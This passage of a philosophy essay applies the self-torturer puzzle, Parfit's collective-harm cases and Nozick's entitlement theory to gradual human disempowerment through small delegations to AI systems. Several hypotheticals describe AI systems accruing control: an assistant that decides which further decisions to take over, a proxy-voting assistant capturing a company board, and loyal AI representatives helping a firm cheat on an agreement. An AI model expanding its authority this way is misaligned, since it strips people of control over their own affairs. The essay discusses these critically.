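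They argue that the preferences become circular because the chooser takes a shortcut and ignores whatever is similar in two options. They propose comparing each setting with setting 0 instead of with its neighbour. In their example, the chooser would have $110,000 at setting 11 and feel slight discomfort about a fifth of the time, and she values the move there from 0 at $60,000. At setting 749 she would have $7.49 million, but her pain would always be great or very great, and she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving there from 0. For settings very close to 0, she needs a more distant point of comparison. This method gives every setting a number, so the ranking can't be circular. Ruth could do the same by asking, for each arrangement, how many free hours would make it exactly as good as deciding everything herself.

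Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think this solves the puzzle. The self-torturer may care only about how he feels at the moment, which a table of frequencies doesn't describe. The puzzle also remains if he *can* feel each increase, as long as the increase is slight and the payment is large. In their version, he receives $100,000 for each advance.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at some late setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Refusing would be strange. But the standard theory treats each choice separately, so if an increase isn't worth the money to the self-torturer, it isn't worth it to Barry either. They conclude that a good solution must let people accept any one step in isolation and still require them to stop before the end of a series, a condition they call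 *Non-Segmentation*.

### What the average shows

In *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer*, Chappell (2016) rejects Non-Segmentation. Suppose 100 equal increases in pain are together not worth 100 equal payments. Then, on average, one increase isn't worth one payment. The first few may be worth it, because the first money matters most or because extra pain is easier to bear when there is little of it. But then the hundredth is a worse trade than average, so it isn't worth taking even for someone who will never get another offer.

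This is the earlier proof, that no series of good steps can end badly, applied to pain and money. It also applies to Ruth. If she would give up 30 hours a week to undo 60 handovers, then the average handover did her more harm than the half hour a week it saved was worth.

The argument requires pain and money to add up on a single scale, which defenders of the circular preferences deny. It also implies that Barry should refuse $100,000 if his pain is bad enough. That is hard to believe when we picture one injection, but we aren't good at picturing the harm of an imperceptible change that lasts for decades. Chappell's argument seems more trustworthy than our reaction to Barry, at least for anyone who agrees that enough money can make up for some pain and that more pain requires more money.

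### Cigarettes and small chances

Smokers often have circular preferences too. As Portmore describes them, they would always rather quit after the next cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider two ways in which cigarettes might cause cancer to argue that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution isn't general enough.

If each cigarette adds a little damage to the lungs, the smoker can look for the point at which further damage outweighs the pleasure. Suppose instead that each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of triggering the disease, say 1 in 100,000. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 95% chance of triggering it. If each cigarette also gives the same pleasure, the trade-off never changes. On the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should therefore smoke either always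 or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because a person who smokes a few cigarettes and quits seems perfectly rational. They think the same about someone who speeds occasionally to avoid being late for a meeting.

The standard answer is more reasonable than it sounds. The first cigarette carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, while the average over the whole habit is about 1 in 309,000 per cigarette, because the disease can only be triggered once. So if 292,000 equal pleasures aren't worth a 95% risk, the first pleasure isn't worth its higher-than-average risk. Someone who smokes ten cigarettes and quits has made ten bad bets, but they are so small that hardly anybody would criticise them.

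Handovers can do harm in both ways. Ruth may get slightly worse at managing money each time she hands over a financial decision, so the thirtieth handover harms her more than the third. She should then look for the month in which the harm outweighs the half hour saved. Or each handover may have a 1% chance of removing something she can't do without, such as her access to the account that controls all the others. Over 60 months that risk adds up to about 45%, but each handover is as risky as the last, so waiting for them to become more dangerous won't help her. Before the first handover, she has to decide whether saving half an hour a week is worth a 1% risk.

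### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop when he reaches it. He will prefer to go on to the next setting, but he knew that when he made the plan. Unless something unforeseen has happened, he should still follow the plan.

White describes a method from Erik Carlson for choosing the stopping point. The self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. Since neighbouring settings are hard to compare, he can compare widely spaced ones, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150, an idea from Quinn. If he clearly prefers 300 to every lower setting of these, but 350 is worse than one of them, he should stop at 300. Ruth could compare her life at the start with her life after 12, 24 and 36 handovers. If 24 is better than 0 and 12, but 36 is worse than 24 and nothing later makes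 up for it, she should plan to stop at 24.

It is less clear why she should keep to the plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that the self-torturer plans to stop at 25, but changes her mind when she gets there and stops at 26. She has more money, feels no different, and has ended up at an acceptable setting, so it is hard to see what mistake she made.

The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that Ruth should expect to regret changing the plan, because once she has abandoned one stopping point, she has little reason to think she will stick to another. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop eventually, because the top setting is plainly unacceptable. They are probably right about perfectly rational people, but if Ruth has already broken one resolution to stop, Bratman's prediction seems safer.

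White has a different objection, about a self-torturer who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken a plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. His main mistake isn't the failure to plan, though we might blame him for that too, because another man who also made no plan would have avoided the main mistake by stopping in good time.

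Under White's solution, the self-torturer may advance only if the advance could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the beginning. If every reasonable plan stops by 300, he shouldn't go to 301, whether or not he ever made a plan. But if his only options had been settings 799 and 800, it would have been reasonable to choose 800 and take the extra $10,000. White's rule therefore satisfies Non-Segmentation. It also explains what goes wrong when the self-torturer compares each setting only with the one before. He considers whether another $10,000 is worth a tiny increase in pain, but never whether all the money gained since setting 300 is worth all the added pain.

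The rule applies only to people who could have planned, meaning that they knew roughly what choices were coming and nothing important has since changed in a way they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Ruth may not meet these conditions. If her assistant could only pay bills when she started, and nobody could have predicted that it would choose her doctor, no plan from the first month covers that choice. She would instead have to ask what plan was reasonable in the earliest month when she could foresee the later handovers.

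### Projects that no single choice can ruin

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution begins with ordinary projects such as writing a book. You wonder whether to read one more newspaper article before you go back to work. Reading it wouldn't stop you from finishing the book, but if you reason this way every time, you will never write it. They call writing the book a *vague project* because there is no exact point at which you complete it, and because you need many sessions of work but no particular one.

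If you need to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops that sell it, you can skip any of the first six, but if you skip them all, you have to stop at the seventh. A vague project has no last point at which you must act. You must do enough over the whole period, and you may work on the project now even when something else would be slightly better at that moment.

The self-torturer has two such projects: living a life relatively free of pain and making enough money. He must succeed at both, so he has to stop somewhere after the early settings and before the pain gets bad, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular setting. If he goes to 1,000, his whole pattern of choices is irrational even if no single choice was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*. Barry can still take his injection, because he faces one choice, not a series.

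Ruth may therefore refuse the twenty-fifth handover without showing that it would harm her. If running her own life is one of her projects and she makes all 60 handovers, she has failed at it, even if she can defend each month's decision. What she knew also matters. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets every earlier step and doesn't expect another. He ends up in the same pain but doesn't seem irrational. A person who lets dozens of separate apps each take over one small decision, and never sees these handovers as a series, is more like him than like Quinn's self-torturer.

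White replies that Tenenbaum and Raffman haven't explained when a project permits us to pass up something better. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, and you can either stay in your office to work on an article or leave and finish it at home. The article is a vague project, but staying would be absurd, because leaving protects your health considerably and the article loses nothing. By the same reasoning, it seems that the self-torturer should take the money every time, because the money is a considerable gain and he can't notice any loss of comfort.

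Chappell objects to the idea that we care about vague categories at all. Suppose a life is clearly "relatively pain-free" up to 19 units of pain and clearly not at 25. It would be ridiculous to mind the 6 units from 19 to 25 more than the 19 units from 0 to 19, just because of how we use that phrase. The argument is persuasive for pain, but less so for agency. To move to another city, Ruth needs some say over her work, her money and her housing. If she hands over all three, she loses the ability to move, whatever we call that change.

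Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the puzzle is a sorites after all. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied this because the self-torturer isn't looking for the last bearable pain. He is asking whether each increase in pain is worth the money. Elson replies that this comparison has a vague boundary too. In a precise version of the case, each advance adds 5 units of value in money, and the total cost of the pain is about 1.33 raised to the power of the setting:

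| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The self-torturer should stop at 10. Advancing to 11 is his first mistake, but it leaves him only 0.8 units worse off, and he doesn't wish he had stayed at 0 until he reaches 16. Real preferences aren't this exact, so the best setting lies in a borderline zone, and its exact location is either unknowable or indeterminate. Each advance seems right because nobody can identify the one that isn't. But the claim that *every* advance is right is a tolerance premise, and it is false. Elson advises stopping anywhere in the zone.

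Elson admits that this doesn't solve the version in which the increments are truly imperceptible. Pain is bad because it feels bad, so if the next setting feels no worse, it is hard to see how refusing $10,000 could be justified. Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument helps because it shows that as the self-torturer moves up the settings, they can't all feel the same.

On Elson's account, at least one of Ruth's handovers was a mistake, though she may never know which, whereas on Tenenbaum and Raffman's account perhaps none was. The two accounts lead to much the same advice, but Elson also addresses people who have already gone too far. He contrasts the self-torturer with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. If the cairn takes 15 stones and the shepherd has time to move only 12, he may as well go home. The self-torturer shouldn't give up in this way, because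 every further advance makes his pain worse. If Ruth only wants to count as running her own life, she is like the shepherd, and once she clearly no longer does, she may as well hand over her remaining decisions. If she wants as much say as possible, she still has a reason to keep each decision she has left.

### Good lives and poor ones

Andreou allows the self-torturer to keep his circular preferences, but points out that he can also judge a setting "poor", "good" or "great" on its own. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, describes how Andreou uses these categories in *Choosing Well* (2023). Unless something unexpected happens, a rational person's series of choices shouldn't leave them in a worse category than one they could have ended up in. No single advance clearly takes the self-torturer from good to poor, so the rule has to apply to the whole series. It sometimes requires him to stop at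 a setting he likes less than the next one.

Thoma agrees that we should judge the whole series, but doubts that we need the categories. A rule from tournament theory can replace them, using only preferences. The rule excludes an option if some rival beats both it and everything it beats. For example, setting 1,000 beats setting 999, but a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money beats 1,000, 999 and anything else that 1,000 beats. The self-torturer therefore shouldn't end up at 1,000. Ruth can exclude the life with all 60 handovers in the same way, if she prefers some earlier arrangement to that life and to everything it beats.

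Thoma also warns that people can be wrong about their categories, just as they can about their preferences. Both summarize what people care about, such as having less pain and more money. Ruth might call an arrangement good because her bills get paid and her calendar is in order, without considering how much she still decides. Andreou's rule wouldn't protect her from that mistake, and neither would Thoma's if her preferences were mistaken in the same way.

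### Where the parallel fails

Even if the self-torturer can't tell one setting from the next, his pain at setting 900 tells him that something is badly wrong. Ruth may feel as content after 50 handovers as she did at the start. A record of her feelings would then show no change, and the argument that some neighbouring settings must feel different wouldn't apply to her, because it relies on the first and last settings feeling different. She would do better to record which decisions she made last month and which ones she could still make if she wanted to.

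This difference makes one part of the puzzle easier. Refusing an imperceptible increase in pain is hard to justify because pain is bad only if it feels bad. But a loss of agency may be bad even if it doesn't feel bad, as Pettit's account of domination implies. So a handover can be bad for Ruth even if she doesn't notice it, and she can justify refusing it without showing that it would feel any different.

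The self-torturer can also try the later settings before he chooses them. He can spend part of a week finding out what setting 900 is like and then return to setting 5. Ruth can let her assistant decide everything for a weekend, but that won't show her what it is like after five years, when she has forgotten how to do most of it herself.

The most important difference is the ability to stop. Quinn says of the self-torturer that "no inability stands in his way". At setting 900 he is in terrible pain, but he can still refuse to go to 901, because he has given up his comfort and not his power to choose. Ruth gives up part of that power every month. If in month 40 she lets the assistant decide which further kinds of decision to take on, she has no choice to make in month 41. Even if she keeps that decision, she may by then know too little about her own finances or work to judge whether to stop.

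All the solutions that tell the chooser where to stop assume that she can follow the advice. If Ruth can no longer stop after the fortieth handover, a plan to stop at the fiftieth is useless to her, and so is permission to refuse further handovers. She has to stop while she still can, which may be well before the handovers themselves stop being worthwhile.

It also changes how Ruth should evaluate the fortieth handover. Portmore contrasts *possibilists*, who judge a step by what the person could go on to do after it, with *actualists*, who judge it by what the person would in fact do. If a self-torturer could stop at setting 1 but wouldn't, possibilists tell him to take the first $10,000 and actualists tell him to refuse it. But they agree about Ruth's fortieth handover if the assistant will certainly go on to take the remaining 20 kinds of decision, because she then neither would nor could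 stop afterwards. On both views, she has to compare keeping 21 kinds of decision with keeping none.

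## Losses too small to notice and losses caused by many people

Ruth can have good reason to refuse a handover even if she would never notice the resulting loss. Many people assume the opposite and treat a loss too small to notice as no loss. Suppose a council makes 100 transfers, each bringing the town a gain of 1 unit and a loss of 1.5, and counts any loss under 2 units as zero. The council will record a gain of 100 units, but the town will be 50 units worse off because it has gained 100 and lost 150.

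The council's verdict also depends on how someone divides the series of transfers. Two transfers together cause a loss of 3, which is over the limit, so the council would weigh that loss against a gain of 2 and refuse, even though it approves the same transfers one at a time. A supplier who knows about the limit can get almost any loss approved by splitting it into small enough pieces.

People also treat small chances as zero. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If 100 reactors have 1,000 parts each, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day, the engineers should expect about one catastrophe every ten days.

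### A bean from every plate

Rounding is harder to correct when the losses come from different people, because nobody is keeping a total. The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an example in 1975, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells. A hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but have some qualms. They notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody gets any detectable pleasure from a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. All 10,000 beans are gone and the villagers are as hungry as the week before, but no single bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice.

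Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains the mistake as Glover sees it. An election has an *absolute threshold*, meaning that once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing. The bean thefts have only a *discrimination threshold*, meaning that each theft has a real effect that is too small to detect. For harms like this, Glover proposes the Principle of Divisibility, which assigns each act its fraction of the harm instead of zero. Taking a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people adds up to taking one lunch, so each bandit has done as much harm as he did the first time.

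Suppose 100 people each have 100 decisions to make. If 100 companies each became the guardian of one person, there would be an outcry. If each company instead took over one decision for everybody, so that one chose their insurance, another their news and another their doctor, the people would still have nothing left to decide. The second arrangement is safer in one way, because someone who quarrels with a company puts only one decision at risk, whereas someone who quarrels with a guardian risks all 100.

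Dividing a total equally among contributors can also give the wrong answer. In one of Parfit's examples, 100 miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform are enough to lift them out. Four are already going. A fifth could join them or, acting alone, save ten other people. If the fifth joins, each person's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so the fifth should apparently join. But the four would have saved all the miners anyway, so the ten others would die needlessly. An equal share measures what each bandit did because each removed 100 beans, but it doesn't measure what anyone did when some of the acts change nothing.

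### The harmless torturers

Parfit's best-known case is about pain instead of beans. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers had one victim, who was already in mild pain. Each torturer turned a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

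If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, it is easy to explain what the torturers do wrong. Each adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and the sum is as great as the pain he used to inflict on one. Parfit believes that pain can change in this way, and argues for it with an example about relieving thirst. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for the men to share. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose that once the cart holds 100 pints, no man would notice another thousandth. If relief that nobody notices isn't relief, the 101st pint does no good, and neither does any later pint. A full pint would then relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. We have to accept that relief can go unnoticed or deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive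 for pains.

Parfit has another explanation for people who would rather deny transitivity or can't believe in unnoticed pain. He argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This principle is most convincing in a case that doesn't involve small effects. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, but it would be ridiculous to conclude that neither did wrong.

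The two explanations have different implications for a torturer who acts alone. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce, and he presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly but knows many people who disagree. If they are right, the harm each torturer does can't explain why the full group's acts were wrong, since the lone torturer does the same harm. Parfit therefore prefers the explanation that appeals to the set of acts, because it is less controversial. A hospital is in the lone torturer's position if it lets software make one barely noticeable choice for each patient and no other institution plans anything similar. By the principle about sets, the hospital does nothing wrong on that account, but it may do wrong if hundreds of institutions are making the same move.

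Parfit defines the group that does a harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If two people poison a well, nobody would have been poisoned had those two and Fred Astaire all acted differently, but Astaire isn't to blame. For effects too small to notice, Parfit condemns people only if they know the facts and believe that enough others will do the same. This excuses many of those who might contribute to gradual disempowerment. A shopkeeper who installs an automated ordering system probably doesn't know what other shops are doing, though the company that has sold the system to 10,000 shops does.

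Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that Parfit assumes it is easy to trace chains of causes and to assign responsibility for individual acts once we look only at the total effect of a set of acts. The objection is stronger for loss of agency than for torture. If a town's residents no longer have any say in who can live there, they may have lost it to software used by lenders, landlords and the planning office, and it may be impossible to work out whose decisions belong in the set.

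### Kagan's case that someone makes a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to explain what is wrong with such acts without appealing to sets. His main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, then one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, and the expected harm is

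25 chickens × 1/25 = 1 chicken.

This is the same as it would be if the butcher ordered one chicken for every chicken sold. In general, if *n* people's acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and each act is equally likely to trigger the harm, then each has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a benefit of *g*/*n*. When *B* is greater than *g*, each act is expected to do more harm than good. The council's calculation about a hidden line worked the same way, except that the council performed all the acts itself.

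The same reasoning applies to skills. Suppose a college trains town planners in classes of 25 and closes a class whenever towns have cut another 25 planning jobs. An official who automates one job is probably right that this won't close a class. But it has a 1 in 25 chance of closing one, so the official should still count an expected loss of one training place.

The argument doesn't apply to someone who knows that their purchase is not a trigger. Kagan imagines being given proof that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. His would be the 67th, which wouldn't cause another crate to be ordered, so he accepts that the usual objection to buying it disappears.

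Kagan argues that the torture case must also have a trigger, even though none is apparent, for much the same reason that the self-torturer's settings can't all feel alike. He imagines a single victim and a thousand people with one switch each. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on, and he is in agony when all of them are. So his answer must change at some point as the switches are turned on, if only slightly, which means that at least one person's switch makes a difference to how he feels. Kagan concludes that a set of acts can't change what anyone feels if each act makes no difference on its own.

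### Nefsky's objection and the replies

Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan had dismissed the sorites too quickly. "In pain" is vague, so a victim in the borderline stretch might deny being in pain with 500 switches on and report it with 501, although the two states feel the same to him. The change in his answer then doesn't show that the 501st switch hurt him. Nefsky thinks that in some cases "no single act serves as a trigger", because the boundaries between the outcomes are themselves vague. Vance (2025), who quotes this passage, accepts the odd consequence that none of the torturers, as Parfit describes them, causes any harm, and that there is no fact about when the victim's pain increases. *What Is the Point of Helping?* also finds Kagan's approach untenable for Nefsky's reasons, and mentions that some people are willing to call these cases merely unfortunate.

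*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) attributes the problem to vague wording. Even though it may be vague whether a lake's fish have a "healthy ability to replenish" themselves, the number of fish left is precise, and every catch changes it. Nye, writing about ecological footprints, also defends the appeal to expected consequences and argues that it can work even when there is no precise fact about whether an outcome is harmful.

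In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, as Kagan claimed, but that this threshold may be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, an act can cross the threshold without doing any morally relevant harm.

That is a real difficulty for pain, but a much smaller one for agency, since a handover could be bad for Ruth without feeling bad. Anyone who accepts this can hold that small, unnoticed handovers do harm, even if the argument about torture is unresolved.

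Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against the appeal to expected consequences. One of his points, as described in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), is that we may learn about buffers in a supply chain that make us confident we are far from any threshold. If the shop throws away unsold chickens every night, one purchase may have much less than a 1 in 25 chance of changing the next order. Similarly, the planning college might have a reserve fund that keeps half-empty classes open. An official who knows the fund is full can automate a job with almost no risk to the college, while one who knows it is nearly empty takes a much bigger risk than 1 in 25. The average of 1 in 25 is the right figure only for an official who doesn't know how full the fund is.

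The official with the full fund may still have a reason to hesitate, since each job cut drains the fund a little. Gunnemyr (2021) defends this kind of reason in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*. One person who takes a shortcut across a lawn brings the grass closer to dying, even though that person doesn't settle whether it will die. On this account, people have a reason to stay off the grass as long as it could still either survive or die, but they lose that reason once it is certain to die whatever they do.

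### Losing an option by not using it

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the "tyranny of small decisions", using the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers took the car, bus or plane whenever that suited them better, and the railway closed for lack of passengers, even though it was the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. Each traveller had chosen how to make one trip, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to live in a town without trains, and they might well have said no.

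Suppose, for example, that 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year on top of fares, or $300,000 in total, to keep the trains available for snowy days. The railway loses $200,000 a year because most of them drive when the roads are clear. It could cover the loss if it could charge people for having the trains available, but it sells only tickets, so it closes and the town is $100,000 a year worse off.

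People could lose human decision-makers in the same way. A bank's customers may use its automated loan service for simple cases and want a person only when something has gone wrong. Each simple case handled automatically makes it harder for the bank to justify paying the person. After a few years, a customer with a complicated case finds nobody to talk to, though most customers would gladly have paid a little to keep somebody there. The proof that no series of good steps can end badly still holds, because at least one of these choices did more harm than good once we include its effect on everyone else. The customer who made it noticed only the time it saved.

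### Firms and states that delegate because their rivals do

Customers can usually put up with slower service if they want to, but a firm competing to survive has less freedom to work slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to become faster and better than people at choosing investments and suppliers, so that firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that give it up. Regulation may add to the pressure, since employers pay taxes and meet safety standards for human workers but have few such obligations for AI systems. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so a firm that wanted to keep human planners might find none to hire.

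Suppose each of ten firms can hand its main decisions to an AI system. A firm that does so gains 3 units. It also reduces people's influence over their economy, so the people at every firm, including its own, lose 1 unit each.

| Firms that delegate | Result for each firm that delegates | Result for each firm that refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
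| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Each of the ten firms is 2 units better off if it delegates than if it doesn't, whatever the others do. But if all ten delegate, each ends up 7 units worse off than if none had. This is a many-person *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each participant does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

An owner might delegate because a loss of 1 unit to each other firm seems too trivial to count. Parfit describes commuters who make this mistake. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus may save ten minutes but delay a thousand other people by two seconds each, which adds up to over half an hour. An owner who added up the effects and cared about the other firms would see that delegating gains 3 units but causes a loss of 10, and would refuse. Refusing does some good even if the other nine firms delegate, because the total is then −63 instead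 of −70.

But the table is only right if a firm can refuse and stay in business. Suppose its customers leave for rivals that give the same work to AI systems. The decisions the owner wanted to keep in human hands then go to machines anyway, and the total is back to −70, or lower if we count the ruined firm. The owner can't stop the process alone and has correctly judged that refusing would achieve nothing, so more careful arithmetic won't help.

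Kulveit and colleagues predict that this will be the usual situation. How far that holds will depend on how much competition an institution faces. A software company with a dozen rivals may have no choice but to hand over control, but a town's only hospital could keep its doctors in charge for years without losing patients to a competitor. Families and courts could also keep people in charge. When such institutions say that everyone else is doing it, they are probably making the commuters' mistake.

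Where refusal is useless, it seems unfair to blame the one who gives in. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) argues that if everyone else is determined to cause a harm whatever you do, it is sensible to excuse you and blame them. But each of the ten owners can say this about the other nine. Parfit argues that people who have done the best they could, given what others were doing, should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better, and whether they could have persuaded it to. An owner who can't usefully refuse alone can still propose a rule that binds all ten firms, which would leave each of them 7 units better off than if they all delegated. An owner who lobbies against that rule can no longer claim to have been forced to delegate.

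States are in a worse position than firms because no government above them can enforce such a rule. Each state may fear that if it insists on human commanders, a rival's machines will react faster. A state that automated its army to keep up with a neighbour would also no longer need its citizens as soldiers, which would give it one less reason to listen to them.

### Whether loyal AI representatives would help

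One of Kulveit's co-authors said in an online discussion of the paper that having AI systems coordinate on people's behalf might not be enough to solve the important collective problems in people's favour, even if everyone had a capable AI representative that faithfully pursued their interests. The co-author wasn't certain, and thought the dispute depended on an empirical question, whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

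The co-author's example was a group of small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make an irrevocable threat, and the weaker ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. Another comparison was with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human advocates who sincerely speak up for them, but these advocates have less time to make money than people who work only for themselves. The advocates lose influence, and the monkeys eventually have to sell the forest.

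Critics, among them the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, are more hopeful. They expect that AI systems loyal to a person or an organisation would see the danger to the people they served and start working on it. One critic compared a properly obedient AI system to prosthetic legs, which make their owner more capable, rather than to bearers carrying a passenger in a sedan chair.

The critics have a strong case about mistakes of arithmetic. A commuter's assistant could easily add up a thousand two-second delays and tell the commuter the total. Representatives could also make it easier for the ten firms to negotiate a rule and check that everyone was keeping it. But a representative loyal to one firm has no reason of its own to keep the rule. If the firm could secretly delegate and gain 2 units, a loyal representative would help it do so unless its owner objected. Greater intelligence would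 help both the firms that cheat and those trying to catch them, and nobody yet knows which would benefit more.

Another difficulty arises no matter who wins that contest. Which powers to keep, and what to give up in return, is among the most important decisions the ten firms or the small states have to make. If they leave it to their representatives and sign an agreement they can't understand, they have handed over another decision, even if the agreement protects their interests very well.

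## Whether free and fair steps make the result acceptable

Suppose the residents of a town understand every agreement they make, nobody deceives or threatens them, and they still end up with almost no say over their own affairs. Some philosophers would say the residents have no legitimate complaint, because whether an outcome is just depends on how people reached it, not on the total of gains and losses.

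### Nozick's principle of just steps

Robert Nozick is the best-known defender of this view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains the tale of the slave, he argues that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly, or received from someone who was entitled to it and gave it up voluntarily. His general principle is that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares just steps to valid inferences, which never lead from truths to a falsehood.

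Nozick's example begins with any distribution of money you consider just, such as equal shares for everyone. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket, and a million people come to watch him over a season. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anybody else, but all the fans were entitled to their 25 cents and chose to spend it this way. People who never went to a game still have what they had before. To keep the shares equal, somebody would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

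The same argument applies to delegated decisions. Suppose a water company has a million shares, one for each resident of a city, and each share carries one vote for the board. An AI assistant offers to vote on behalf of anyone who would rather not read the annual report. Each resident gives up almost nothing by accepting, since a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Once 500,001 residents have accepted, the company that runs the assistant can choose the whole board. By Nozick's principle, this outcome is just if the original ownership of the shares was just.

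The principle is about whether a result is just, not how good it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held in 2001 that a society may enforce only respect for negative rights (rights against interference). So a defender of the council's hundred transfers can admit that the town ended up at −100 and still deny that anyone wronged the townspeople or may force them to stop. The earlier calculations don't refute this position, though it gives the townspeople no reason to be glad of the result.

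Nozick applies his principle to an imagined society in which people sell rights over themselves one kind at a time, such as the right to decide which drugs to take, until everybody owns a share in everybody else and a shareholders' meeting governs them all. He doesn't find the result attractive, but he doesn't think anyone has acted unjustly.

### Power that nobody agreed to

Cohen (1995), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, answers that the fans agreed to less than Nozick assumes. Someone may gladly pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play without being willing to make him much richer than everyone else. One reason to limit how much a person may own is to prevent them from gaining too much power over others, and this concern makes the ticket sales look less harmless. Fans who cared about how much power Chamberlain might gain might decide the games weren't worth it.

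Cohen also denies that people outside the exchange keep what they had, because what you can do with your share depends on what others hold. In the water company example, nobody took anything from the 499,999 residents who refused the assistant, and they still have one vote each, but they now lose even if they all vote the same way. They never agreed to this change, and before it they could win by persuading enough of their neighbours.

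Nozick's defender can reply that people have no right to be on the winning side. If 500,001 residents had joined a party and always voted as its leader wished, the minority would also have lost every time, and few would call that unjust. This is a good reply as long as members can leave the party and residents can take their votes back from the assistant before the next meeting, because the minority can then still try to persuade its neighbours. If residents can't take their votes back, a single offer that looked fair has decided every future election.

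The wider dispute is whether economic choices deserve the same protection as political ones. Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) credits Cohen with refuting the idea that people must accept inequality to preserve liberty. A chapter on Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) argues that the distinction between "civil" and "economic" rights is arbitrary, since what people do with their assets expresses their values. Anyone who rejects this distinction has to explain why people may not sell their votes in public elections, and if the reason is that votes give power over other people, it also applies to the water company.

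### Agreements that undermine later agreements

John Rawls objects that even if people start from a just state and deal honestly with each other, many separate and seemingly fair agreements are likely to undermine the conditions that made them fair over a long period. Wealth becomes concentrated among a few people, and those without it lose their fair chance at education, jobs and political influence. This can happen even if no one misjudged any individual agreement.

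Suppose a bookkeeping office has fixed costs of $6,000 a month and spends another $30 on each customer. The service is worth at most $100 a month to anyone. An AI company offers the same service for slightly less than the office charges, and customers start to leave.

| Customers left at the office | What the office has to charge | Most that the AI company can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $60 | Just under $60 |
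| 100 | $90 | Just under $90 |
| 85 | About $101, so it closes | $100 |

The last customer signs the same contract as the first, without fraud or threats, but has nowhere else to go, while the first could have stayed at the office for $60. Nozick's principle requires every step to be just, and Rawls argues that earlier steps can change whether a later one is just.

Rawls therefore wants rules for the system as a whole, such as inheritance laws and taxes that keep property from becoming too concentrated. He compares them to the draft in professional basketball, in which the weakest teams choose new players first. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year, even when the champions have won fairly, and everyone knows about it in advance.

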